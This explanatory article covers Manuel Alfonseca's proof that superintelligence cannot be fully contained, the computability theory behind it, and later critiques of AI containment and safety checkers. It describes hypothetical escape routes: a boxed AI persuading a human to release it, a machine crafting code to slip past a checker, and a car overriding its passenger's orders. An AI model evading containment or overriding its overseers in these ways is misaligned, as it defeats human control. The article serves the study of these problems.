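# Manuel Alfonseca's argument that superintelligence cannot be contained, and his doubts about strong AI

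## Who Manuel Alfonseca is, and the computing ideas his argument uses

Manuel Alfonseca, born in Madrid in 1946, is a Spanish computer scientist, science writer and novelist. In the debate on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), he is known mainly for one paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). In it, he and his coauthors argue that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. They start from the classic result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. They reason that a program able to detect in advance all the harm other programs might do could also decide this, so no such detector can exist.

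Alfonseca doubts that anyone will build the machine his theorem is about. He told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, that if machines never reach even human-level intelligence, the theorem becomes "just a theoretical exercise".

### Career

Alfonseca studied telecommunications engineering at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, where he received his doctorate in 1971, and he added a degree in computer science in 1976. He worked at IBM from 1972 to 1994, according to his web page, *Summarized biographical information*. There he worked at the scientific centre that IBM shared with the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, and he became a Senior Technical Staff Member in 1986. He has taught at the Universidad Autónoma since 1993 and is now an honorary professor there. By his account, he directed its engineering school, the Escuela Politécnica Superior, from 2001 to 2004. The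 university's annual research report, *Memoria de Investigación Año 2004*, shows that a new director took over after elections on 2 December 2004.

Most of Alfonseca's research concerns systems that follow formal rules. His *Selection of publications* lists decades of work on interpreters for the programming language APL, cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed local rules) and grammars that generate fractals. His textbooks include *Teoría de Autómatas y Lenguajes Formales* (2007), on automata and formal languages, the part of computer science where students usually first meet the halting problem. AI risk was a new subject for him. The closest of his earlier journal articles is a short 2014 piece in Spanish on whether the Turing test is enough to define artificial intelligence.

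He also writes for the general public. He has published several popular science books and 34 novels, one of which won the Lazarillo Award, a Spanish prize for children's literature, in 1988. Since 2014 he has written a science blog in Spanish, and most of its posts are also available in English.

### The paper and its authors

Alfonseca had known the paper's second author, Manuel Cebrian, for more than ten years. In 2004 Cebrian held a research-training grant in Alfonseca's group at the Universidad Autónoma, and from 2005 the two published together on data compression, computer-generated music and the detection of plagiarism. For the containment paper they joined four others. The published version gives these affiliations for Alfonseca's five co-authors:

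- Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, Center for Humans & Machines, Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin
- Antonio Fernández Anta, IMDEA Networks Institute, Madrid
- Lorenzo Coviello, University of California San Diego
- Andrés Abeliuk, University of Chile

The first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), appeared as a preprint on arXiv on 4 July 2016. Alfonseca and colleagues submitted the paper to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2020, and the journal published it in January 2021 in its special track on AI and society (volume 70, pages 65 to 76).

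The theorem and its proof are the same in both versions, but the abstract's claim is a little narrower in the second. In 2016 the authors wrote that "such containment" is impossible in principle; in 2021 they wrote "total containment". The added word is important because the proof concerns a guarantee without any errors. The publicity omitted it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release of 11 January, *Computer Scientists* (2021), carried the headline that "we" would be unable to control superintelligent machines. The press covered the story so widely that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) answered the paper in February with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021).

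### What the paper means by control

Alfonseca and his colleagues rely on *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the methods of control. Bostrom describes control as a principal-agent problem, like the one an employer has with an employee, in which humans (the principal) want the machine (the agent) to act in their interests. He sorts the proposed methods into two classes. Capability control limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection tries to give it acceptable goals from the start. Alfonseca and his colleagues list four methods from each class in a table.

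| Class | Method | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confine the machine physically, or limit its sensors, its actuators and the information that passes in and out |
| Capability control | Incentives | Make it depend on rewards that humans control |
| Capability control | Stunting | Run it on inferior hardware or give it inferior data |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Set triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous |
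| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program ethical principles into it, such as Asimov's laws of robotics |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teach it to behave within certain constraints |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for choosing better moral rules |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Add AI to a system that is already benign, such as a human brain |

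The authors describe known weaknesses of these methods, mostly through scenarios. Sealing a machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, limits the good it can do as well as the harm. If people let the machine answer questions, it may persuade one of them to release it; the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers to reduce that danger. A machine that works for rewards may doubt that humans will deliver them. A superintelligence given the well-meant goal of maximising happiness in the world might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast simulations of happy thoughts.

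Scenarios of this sort can make a method look weak, but they cannot rule out that somebody will find a better one. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore suppose that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language, and ask whether an algorithm could apply it. By their definition, a superintelligent machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the outside world whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The second condition excludes simply switching everything off.

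This definition of control is narrower than the table suggests. The controller receives a finished program with its input and must either let it run or block it, as a perfect tripwire would. Motivation selection mostly happens earlier, while people are still building the program, and the definition doesn't cover that stage. The standard is also very strict. When Yuan asked about machines of merely human ability, Alfonseca asked in reply whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances.

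### Algorithms, Turing machines and universal machines

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions, like those for long division, that can be followed without judgement. Many algorithms answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given whole number is even. Computer scientists call a question decidable if a single algorithm can answer it correctly in a finite time for every possible input. Evenness is decidable because checking the last digit always gives the answer. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly in a finite time for every input.

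A question can be shown to be decidable by producing an algorithm that answers it, but showing that it is undecidable means ruling out every possible algorithm, which requires an exact definition of "algorithm". Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each of which holds a symbol or is blank, and the machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. At each step, it reads the current cell. Its rules determine, from the cell's contents and the machine's state, what to write in the cell, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next.

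A machine might have two rules: it moves right from a blank cell and stops on a cell with a 1. If there is a 1 to the right of the starting point, the machine reaches it and stops. On an empty tape, it moves right forever. Whether a machine halts can therefore depend on its input as well as its rules.

Turing machines are simple, but they can carry out every algorithm devised so far. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the assumption that they can carry out every possible algorithm. Under this assumption, results about Turing machines also apply to computer programs in any language and on any hardware.

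The rules of a Turing machine can be written as text on a tape. Turing used this to describe a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. The universal machine reads a tape containing a description of the other machine, followed by that machine's input, and produces the same result the other machine would. An ordinary computer does much the same when it runs installed software. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of a superintelligent machine requires its program to be able to simulate a universal machine.

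Because programs are text, a program can take another program, or even itself, as input. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

### Why no algorithm decides halting

The halting problem is to find one algorithm that decides, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop a minute later. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five states, found by Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock in 1989, that starts on a blank tape and runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts.

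A halting algorithm would have to do more than that, for instance analyse the program's code. The following argument shows that no halting algorithm can exist. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, describe this version of the argument as one of the most common today.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program H that solves the halting problem. Given any program and any input, H always finishes, and it correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
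2. Use H as a component of a new program, Q. The input to Q is the text of some program P. Q begins by using H to find out whether P would halt if P received its own text as input.
3. Q then does the opposite. If H answers "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", Q stops at once.
4. Q is a program too, so it has a text. Run Q with its own text as input.
5. Suppose that Q halts. Then H, which is always right, must have answered "halts", and on that answer Q goes into its endless loop. So Q does not halt.
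6. Suppose instead that Q runs forever. Then H must have answered "runs forever", and on that answer Q stops at once. So Q halts.

Either way there is a contradiction. A beginner could write every part of Q except H, so H cannot exist.

The argument also shows how to construct a counterexample to any program proposed as a solution. One can mechanically build the matching Q from the program's code. When the program has to judge Q running on Q's own text, it will either give the wrong answer or never finish. A programmer could add a special rule for that case, but the repaired program would be a different program, with a new Q that defeats it in the same way.

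Alfonseca and colleagues credit the result to Turing, as textbooks commonly do. Hamkins and Nenu found that his 1936 paper does not contain the word "halt". Turing designed his machines to print digits forever, and he proved other questions undecidable, including whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. That question and the halting problem are equally hard. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the later proof rests on his ideas.

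### What can still be decided

The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs. It does not make any particular program unpredictable, and for many programs the answer is easy. A program that counts down from ten and then ends will halt, and one whose only instruction is to repeat itself will run forever. The answer is just as clear for whole families of programs. For example, any program without loops or other repetition must halt because it runs out of instructions.

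Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a machine halts even when no computer could run it to the end step by step. In 2010, Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that halts only after a number of steps that takes more than 36,500 digits to write down. Other cases are as hard as unsolved problems in mathematics. It is easy to write a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Deciding whether that program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

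In the published version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues added a note on this point that is not in the preprint. They write that the result "does not assert that no program can be predicted to halt", only that not every program can be. An algorithm can avoid wrong answers if it may reply "don't know" or run forever without answering for some programs. The proof rules out only an algorithm that answers correctly for every program.

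## The proof that no program can detect every harmful program

### Harm and Control

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine by its program, R, and its input, D, which is the state of the world as the machine receives it. The machine computes an output, R(D), and acts on the world accordingly. To contain the machine, a control strategy must block R(D) if and only if there is reason to predict harm.

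The authors divide the containment problem into two functions:

- **Harm(R, D)** returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not. Computing this correctly for every R and D is the harming problem.
- **Control(R, D)** calls Harm(R, D). If the answer is TRUE, it disables R(D). If the answer is FALSE, it allows R(D) to run.

Harm must always finish, because Control waits for its answer. It must also do no harm itself, so the authors conclude that it has to simulate R(D) in isolation from the outside world. This is too strong, because Harm might analyse R's code instead. But the proof does not depend on the conclusion and applies to every possible method.

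### How a harm detector would solve the halting problem

Computer scientists usually prove that a new problem is undecidable by a reduction. They show that any solution to it would also solve a problem that they already know to be undecidable, in this case the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues make the connection with a short program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine, and it has two instructions:

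1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm reaches the second instruction only if T halts on I. The first instruction is harmless because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I.

Suppose that somebody has written a correct Harm. To find out whether T halts on I, a programmer gives Harm the text of HaltHarm as the program and the pair (T, I) as its input. The answer TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it runs forever. Nobody has to run HaltHarm, and Harm always answers in a finite time. This method would work for every T and I, so it would be a halting algorithm. No halting algorithm exists, so no correct Harm exists. This is the paper's Theorem 1, which states that the harming problem is undecidable.

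Running HaltHarm in a sealed simulation would not be enough, because if T never halts, the simulation never ends and Harm never returns FALSE.

A correct Harm could settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, by deciding whether a single program is harmful. The conjecture is still open; Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as unproved in December 2026. A Turing machine with only 25 states can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one, according to Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. Let T be this machine, started on a blank tape. If the conjecture is false, T halts at the first counterexample and HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If the conjecture is true, T searches forever and HaltHarm is harmless.

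Until recently the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would have served just as well, because a 744-state machine encodes it in the same way. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 using the company's internal Claude models. HaltHarm with that machine is therefore now known to be harmless. Theorem 1 still stands, because proving one conjecture does not provide a method for every T.

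### From detecting harm to containing programs

The authors conclude from Theorem 1 that the containment problem is incomputable. Their version of Control calls Harm, but that alone does not prove the conclusion, since another version might work without Harm. The missing step is to show that any correct Control can be converted into a correct Harm. The conversion replaces the instruction that disables R(D) with one that prints TRUE, and the instruction that allows R(D) with one that prints FALSE. Theorem 1 rules out a correct Harm, so a correct Control cannot exist either.

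This step assumes that Control decides before R(D) starts. A monitor that let HaltHarm run, and stopped it only when it called HarmHumans(), would not need to predict whether T halts.

The result so far is about containing arbitrary programs. To extend it to a superintelligence, the authors also assume that such a machine could run any program on any input.

### What the theorem rules out

By Theorem 1, no single algorithm can take every program R and every input D, finish in a finite time, and correctly report whether R(D) harms humans. Every proposed detector fails on at least one program and input, but no single program and input defeats every detector. For any one such pair, either a detector that always prints TRUE or one that always prints FALSE gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which.

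The authors conclude from this that people will, at best, have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when they decide whether a machine is harmful. That is true only if the checker must always return a verdict and can never return "don't know".

The proof also relies on several idealisations, including unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so it has a finite number of possible configurations. If a program that receives no new input returns to an earlier configuration, it will repeat itself forever. A checker with enough memory of its own could therefore always determine whether the program halts, by simulating it until it either halts or repeats a configuration. This is little help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible configurations.

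The harmful routine is another idealisation. Alfonseca and colleagues do not define harm. They assume that a routine is available which plainly causes it, and the proof requires no other assumption about harm. If HarmHumans() is replaced with a routine that plays a tune, the same argument shows that no program can detect every program that will play the tune. The theorem is therefore about predicting what programs do in general, and its proof does not require the program to be intelligent. Anyone writing a real Harm would first have to define harm, which may be the harder task.

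The proof requires a checker to classify every program correctly, so a false alarm counts as a failure just as a missed danger does. If only one kind of error counted, the problem would be trivial, because a checker could block every program to avoid missing a danger or allow every program to avoid false alarms. Any useful checker falls between these extremes, and the theorem does not quantify how accurate it can be.

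### Busy beavers and programs of a fixed size

Alfonseca and his colleagues compare containment with a problem that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, to show how hard prediction is even for tiny programs. Of all the Turing machines with n states and two symbols, some halt when started on a blank tape and others run forever. The busy beaver is the halting machine that leaves the most nonblank symbols on its tape. Alfonseca and his colleagues imagine a controller that has to stop programs from behaving as busy beavers instead of from harming people.

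No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. The connection with halting is easiest to see by counting steps instead of symbols. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes from a blank tape. Anyone who knew S(n) could run an n-state machine from a blank tape for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is also undecidable.

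When the paper appeared in 2021, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only up to four states. The best known five-state machine was Marxen and Buntrock's, which writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it, so one of them might have been the real busy beaver. The record for six states was more than 10^18,267 symbols.

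An online collaboration called bbchallenge has since settled the five-state case. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof that S(5) is exactly 47,176,870, written for Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Blanchard and colleagues write that there are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but removing duplicates and irrelevant variants leaves only 181,385,789 for the proof to cover. Since no universal method exists, the collaborators wrote a series of "deciders", programs that each settle a large family of machines. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Of the machines that halt, the one that held the record in 2021 does take the most steps and write the most symbols. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state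 case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

The result illustrates a remark in the 2021 paper that the busy beaver problem can be decided for any given n, but that the algorithm must become more complex without limit as n grows. There are only finitely many two-symbol machines with n states, so a program could simply contain the list of correct verdicts for them, but no program can produce the correct list for every n.

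A correct list can exist without anyone being able to find it. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still describes the six-state case as unsolved, and to solve it mathematicians will have to determine whether a machine called Antihydra halts. Antihydra's behaviour depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which an even number n is followed by 3n/2 and an odd number n by (3n − 1)/2. The machine halts only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A probability estimate makes that extremely unlikely, but nobody has proved that it never happens. For larger machines, there are limits even to what mathematicians could prove. Blanchard and colleagues report that Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, is not strong enough to prove the value of S(748).

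Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligent machine with an arbitrarily large number of states would be harder than recognising busy beavers. But a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to predict. Antihydra has only six states and nobody knows whether it halts, whereas a program with a million lines and no repetition certainly does. The comparison with busy beavers shows that some very small programs are extremely hard to predict, but it gives no reason to think that every large one is.

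### Whether anyone could recognise a superintelligence

Alfonseca and his co-authors make a second claim from computability theory: "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They base it on Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953. In their wording, any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others do not. Taken literally, this is false. The physicist Matthew Fox gives a counterexample in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024): having a particular number of states, such as five, is a non-trivial property, yet anyone can check it by counting.

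Rice's theorem concerns the function that a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. A property of such functions is non-trivial if at least one program computes a function with the property and at least one computes a function without it. The theorem states that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. One of the paper's examples is whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker does. The theorem does not cover a program's length, speed or use of memory, because two programs can differ in all of these and still compute the same function.

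The proof uses the same device as HaltHarm. It starts with a property that the function with no outputs lacks. (If that function has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) A new program first runs T on I, then behaves like some program that has the property. It has the property if T halts on I, but if T runs forever, the new program never gives any output and so lacks the property. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

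Rice's theorem therefore applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence depends only on a program's inputs and outputs. Fox doubts that it does. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each query, he argues, its replies might have been impressive, but the delay would plausibly have changed people's view of how intelligent it was. He also points out that a superintelligence should beat humans at every intellectual activity, including bullet chess, where players have very little time. Every program has slower versions that compute the same function. If only the fast versions count as superintelligent, superintelligence is not a property of the function, and Rice's theorem cannot show that it is undecidable.

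Fox makes a similar argument about containment. Under his definition, a contained machine must give safe outputs and must not leak dangerous information while it works, for example by writing a secret on its tape and then erasing it. Two machines could compute the same function even though only one of them leaks, so Rice's theorem does not apply to containment in his sense. He accepts that it does apply if containment depends only on outputs, which is how he reads Alfonseca and colleagues. His objection does not affect Theorem 1, because the HaltHarm proof does not use Rice's theorem.

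A property that Rice's theorem does not cover may still be undecidable. Fox proves that a set of machines is undecidable if it contains at least one complete family of machines computing the same function, plus a finite number of machines from families that are not complete. He does not show that superintelligence fits this description, and he regards the question as open.

A variation on HaltHarm suggests that requiring speed would not make superintelligence decidable. Suppose that S is a fast, superintelligent program, and that a new program first runs T on I for as many steps as its own input has characters. If T has not halted by then, the new program answers as S would; otherwise, it prints nonsense. If T never halts, the new program always gives the same answers as S, with only a small delay. If T does halt, the new program prints nonsense for every input above a certain length. If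 the first case counts as superintelligence and the second does not, an algorithm that recognised every superintelligent program would again solve the halting problem.

This example also shows that the formal question may matter little in practice. If T halted only after a trillion steps, the new program would fail only on inputs of at least a trillion characters, and its users might never notice. People could recognise a superintelligence by testing that particular system, without an algorithm that could classify every possible program from its code. Alfonseca and colleagues begin their paper with machines that have beaten the best humans at chess, checkers and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and matches against human players established that. Researchers could likewise compare a particular system with the leading experts in many fields. The results would not prove how it would perform on every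 possible input, but they could be strong evidence that it was superintelligent.

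## What the theorem does and does not show about real AI systems

Theorem 1 is about a checker that has to classify every possible program, but people who build an AI system want to know about one program, which they designed and can inspect. Alfonseca and his colleagues need further premises to extend the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, and most of the published criticism is about those premises.

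### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues reason as follows:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm humans (Theorem 1).
2. A superintelligence's program, R, can simulate a universal machine. Its input, D, is the state of the world, which includes every input that a universal machine could run.
3. The language of R contains at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans and takes a finite time.
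4. A superintelligence could therefore run any Turing machine on any input, so no algorithm can compute whether it will do harm, and its containment is incomputable.

The paper calls steps 2 and 3 Assumption 2, and the conclusion about containment is its Corollary 3.

A very simple program can satisfy Assumption 2 and still be safe. One example is a universal interpreter, which reads the description of any Turing machine, simulates it, and writes the result on its own tape. The language it is written in may even contain HarmHumans(), but the interpreter never calls that operation and gives the simulated machines no way to reach it. Nobody can predict in general which of its simulations will stop, but the interpreter is harmless on every input, so a checker that always answers FALSE for it is always right.

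The conclusion therefore requires that the machine's harmful actions depend on how arbitrary computations turn out, not just that the machine can simulate any program. HaltHarm is designed to have this property. It is one fixed program, and no algorithm can decide which of its inputs lead to harm. An AI system would also have the property if it obeyed every request, including a request to run some program and attack someone if the program stopped. A system that refused all requests to attack people could refuse this one without knowing whether the program stops.

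### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar objection in February 2021. They accepted the core of the argument, which they traced to Rice's 1953 result, but denied that it makes AI safety impossible. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Engineers likewise reason about particular programs every day. Specialists in formal verification, who prove mathematically that a particular program meets a stated specification, have guaranteed that an operating system was implemented correctly.

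The Cambridge researchers also reject Assumption 2. They argue that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that such an AI could still solve the problems people want solved. Alfonseca and his colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. The Cambridge researchers reply that although people could execute any program, they choose what to do for reasons, which makes them hard to predict but not unpredictable in principle.

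The appeal to particular programs is not enough by itself, since HaltHarm is a particular program too. The argument therefore depends mostly on the point about design, and practice has moved away from the design that CSER had in mind. Many AI systems now write code and submit it for execution. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that must decide from the code alone whether each such program may run. No human designed these programs, so the gatekeeper's situation is much closer to the setting of Theorem 1.

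Even so, hard cases seem to be rare unless somebody looks for them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs in a simple language with one forbidden operation, and only 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 64 steps missed two unsafe ones, and a test of 128 steps missed none, leaving aside programs whose status he could not settle. He then wrote a program against each of eight gatekeepers, designed to obtain the gatekeeper's verdict on it and do the opposite. Only the gatekeeper that simulated its opponent for the whole permitted running time gave the right verdict.

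Random programs are a poor guide to the code that a superintelligence would write. CSER points out in its response that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but a machine trying to get past a checker would have a reason to make that effort. CSER also concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when nothing about them is undecidable.

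Roman Yampolskiy is much more pessimistic about control than the Cambridge researchers, but he agrees with them about the proof. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". He accepts that designers could in theory choose a particular AI with the safety properties they want, but he doubts that they will. He notes that about 10,000 people attended a leading machine learning conference and perhaps 100 went to its safety workshop. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have about a 9% chance of producing the first general AI. Otherwise, he writes, people would have to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

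That estimate depends on conference attendance being a good guide to who will build general AI. "Arbitrary" also has a different meaning there than in the theorem. A program whose developers neglected safety may be very hard to analyse, but it is still a single program, and Theorem 1 does not imply that its safety is undecidable.

### A checker that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe

Alfonseca and his colleagues anticipated the suggestion that engineers could limit themselves to programs they can check. They reply that a superintelligence under such limits could not help with society's hardest problems, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They add that approximate checks would still leave some errors. They also acknowledge that billions of programs run today without any formal guarantee and that people are right to trust their phones. But they say it is "not obvious" whether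 the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence.

These replies leave out a cautious checker, which allows a program to run only if it finds a proof, within a fixed time, that the program will do no harm. If its definition of harm is right and its rules of proof are sound, it blocks every harmful program. It also blocks some safe ones. For example, HaltHarm is safe when the machine it is given runs forever, but the checker blocks it if it finds no proof in time that the machine does so. Theorem 1 does not rule out this checker, because the paper's definition of containment also requires that every harmless program be allowed to run.

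Yuan reported the co-author Iyad Rahwan as saying that people would not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, and that this would make the algorithm "unusable". The cautious checker avoids this practical difficulty because it has a deadline and keeps the program switched off until then.

Pérez-Acle proves that no sound checker, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, can approve every safe program. For any such checker, he constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the checker would have approved an unsafe program. A sound checker therefore accepts no certificate for this program, so the search never ends and the program stays safe. In his experiments, the program was fewer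 than 1,000 characters longer than the checker.

However, a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the programs the gatekeeper must allow, and A the programs it does allow. Pérez-Acle requires that O ⊆ A ⊆ P, which means the gatekeeper allows everything it must and nothing unsafe. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this requirement exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. Under his safety rule, no such set exists if O contains every safe program, but one is easy to find if O contains only programs of one simple, recognisable form.

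A cautious checker's usefulness would therefore depend on whether it could prove that the programs people need are safe. Pérez-Acle's figures from toy programs show how much the method of proof matters. In a test on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, his proof methods settled 98.2% of the safety cases and made no mistakes. A cruder rule rejects any program that contains the forbidden operation. Applied to small finite-state models, it allowed 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

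A limit on running time makes the safety question decidable, since the checker can run the program in an isolated environment until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, any checker that is always right must work for about as long as the program is allowed to run. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

### Who would define harm

Pérez-Acle writes that his forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". A checker can look for an instruction that deletes a file or opens a network connection, but harm to humans depends on facts outside the program. The same code could send a payment that settles a debt or one that finances a crime. Somebody would also have to decide which risks are acceptable, such as whether a medical system may recommend surgery that kills one patient in a thousand. If every such risk counted as harm, the cautious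 checker would block almost everything useful. Narrower rules are easier to check but may leave out something dangerous.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written a "judge", a program that looks at an AI system's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable. No algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether all its outputs will satisfy the judge. But designers can add a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any unacceptable one with an output that the judge approves. If the AI always halts, the combined system always satisfies the judge. Melo and colleagues write that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

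An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of calculations on each input. Language models halt because developers limit the length of their answers. An AI agent, however, runs a language model repeatedly in a loop that may never end, and a judge that approves each output separately gives no guarantee about the whole sequence. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems that must halt. They suggest a counter that stops the system after a set number of steps, whatever its goals are. They also suggest a goal of the form U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any reward. The penalty works only if the system pursues U, and they prove that no algorithm can decide for every trained system whether it pursues the goal its designers intended.

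Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that halting and finite memory help only with one fixed system. A general AI might rewrite its own program, and he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every certified system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified permanently, and he regards such systems as no longer general. But this result, too, is about all systems and all changes. A cautious checker could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, but his theorems don't measure how much generality would be lost.

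### Formal verification since 2021

In 2021 Alfonseca and his colleagues considered formal verification unusable for superintelligence. They wrote that its techniques worked only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as train scheduling. A superintelligence would run programs in Turing-complete languages, which can express any algorithm, and would take the state of the world as its input. But using a Turing-complete language does not by itself rule out verification. Operating systems are written in such languages too, and CSER's response cited one that had already been verified.

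Cautious checkers are also in use. Pérez-Acle's examples include eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the kernel, the core of an operating system. The eBPF verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe. Another example is proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that the recipient's computer checks. Finding such a proof may take a very long time, but checking it is mechanical and always ends.

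With this division of labour, an AI system could write both a program and the proof of its safety, and nobody would need to trust the AI. The idea has become more practical as AI systems have learned to find difficult proofs. Melo and colleagues support a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build powerful AI only from components with proven safety properties.

Neural networks remain very hard to verify. A network with an L-bit input has 2^L possible inputs, a finite number that could in principle be checked in full, but an input of only 1,000 bits already gives more than 10^301, far too many to check in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into regions where the network's behaviour is simple. A more modest aim is to verify the ordinary software around a network, such as its sandbox and permissions. The containment failures that AI companies disclosed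 in 2026 had practical causes such as misconfiguration.

### Other impossibility results

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey several dozen results and sort them by the mechanism behind them:

- **Deduction:** limits on what anyone can prove or compute
- **Indistinguishability:** data that fit several explanations equally well
- **Induction:** limits on what anyone can infer from finite experience
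- **Trade-offs:** goals that nobody can fully achieve together
- **Intractability:** problems that require too much time, memory or other resources

"Impossibility Results in AI: A Survey" classes the containment theorem as a deductive result, along with the work of Gödel and Turing, and concludes that such results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That fairly describes what Theorem 1 rules out. Some of the other results in the survey may matter more to anyone trying to define harm. One shows that a person's behaviour does not reveal their preferences without further assumptions, even if the observer favours simple explanations.

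Yampolskiy's case against control is broader than the containment theorem. He asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop in the middle of the highway, pull over at the first safe place, or guess that the passenger wants a restroom and drive to a rest stop. It might also ignore orders and take the passenger to a gym because exercise would be beneficial. The passenger loses control as the car relies more on its own judgement. But leaving people in charge is not safe, because they can give malicious or contradictory orders. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

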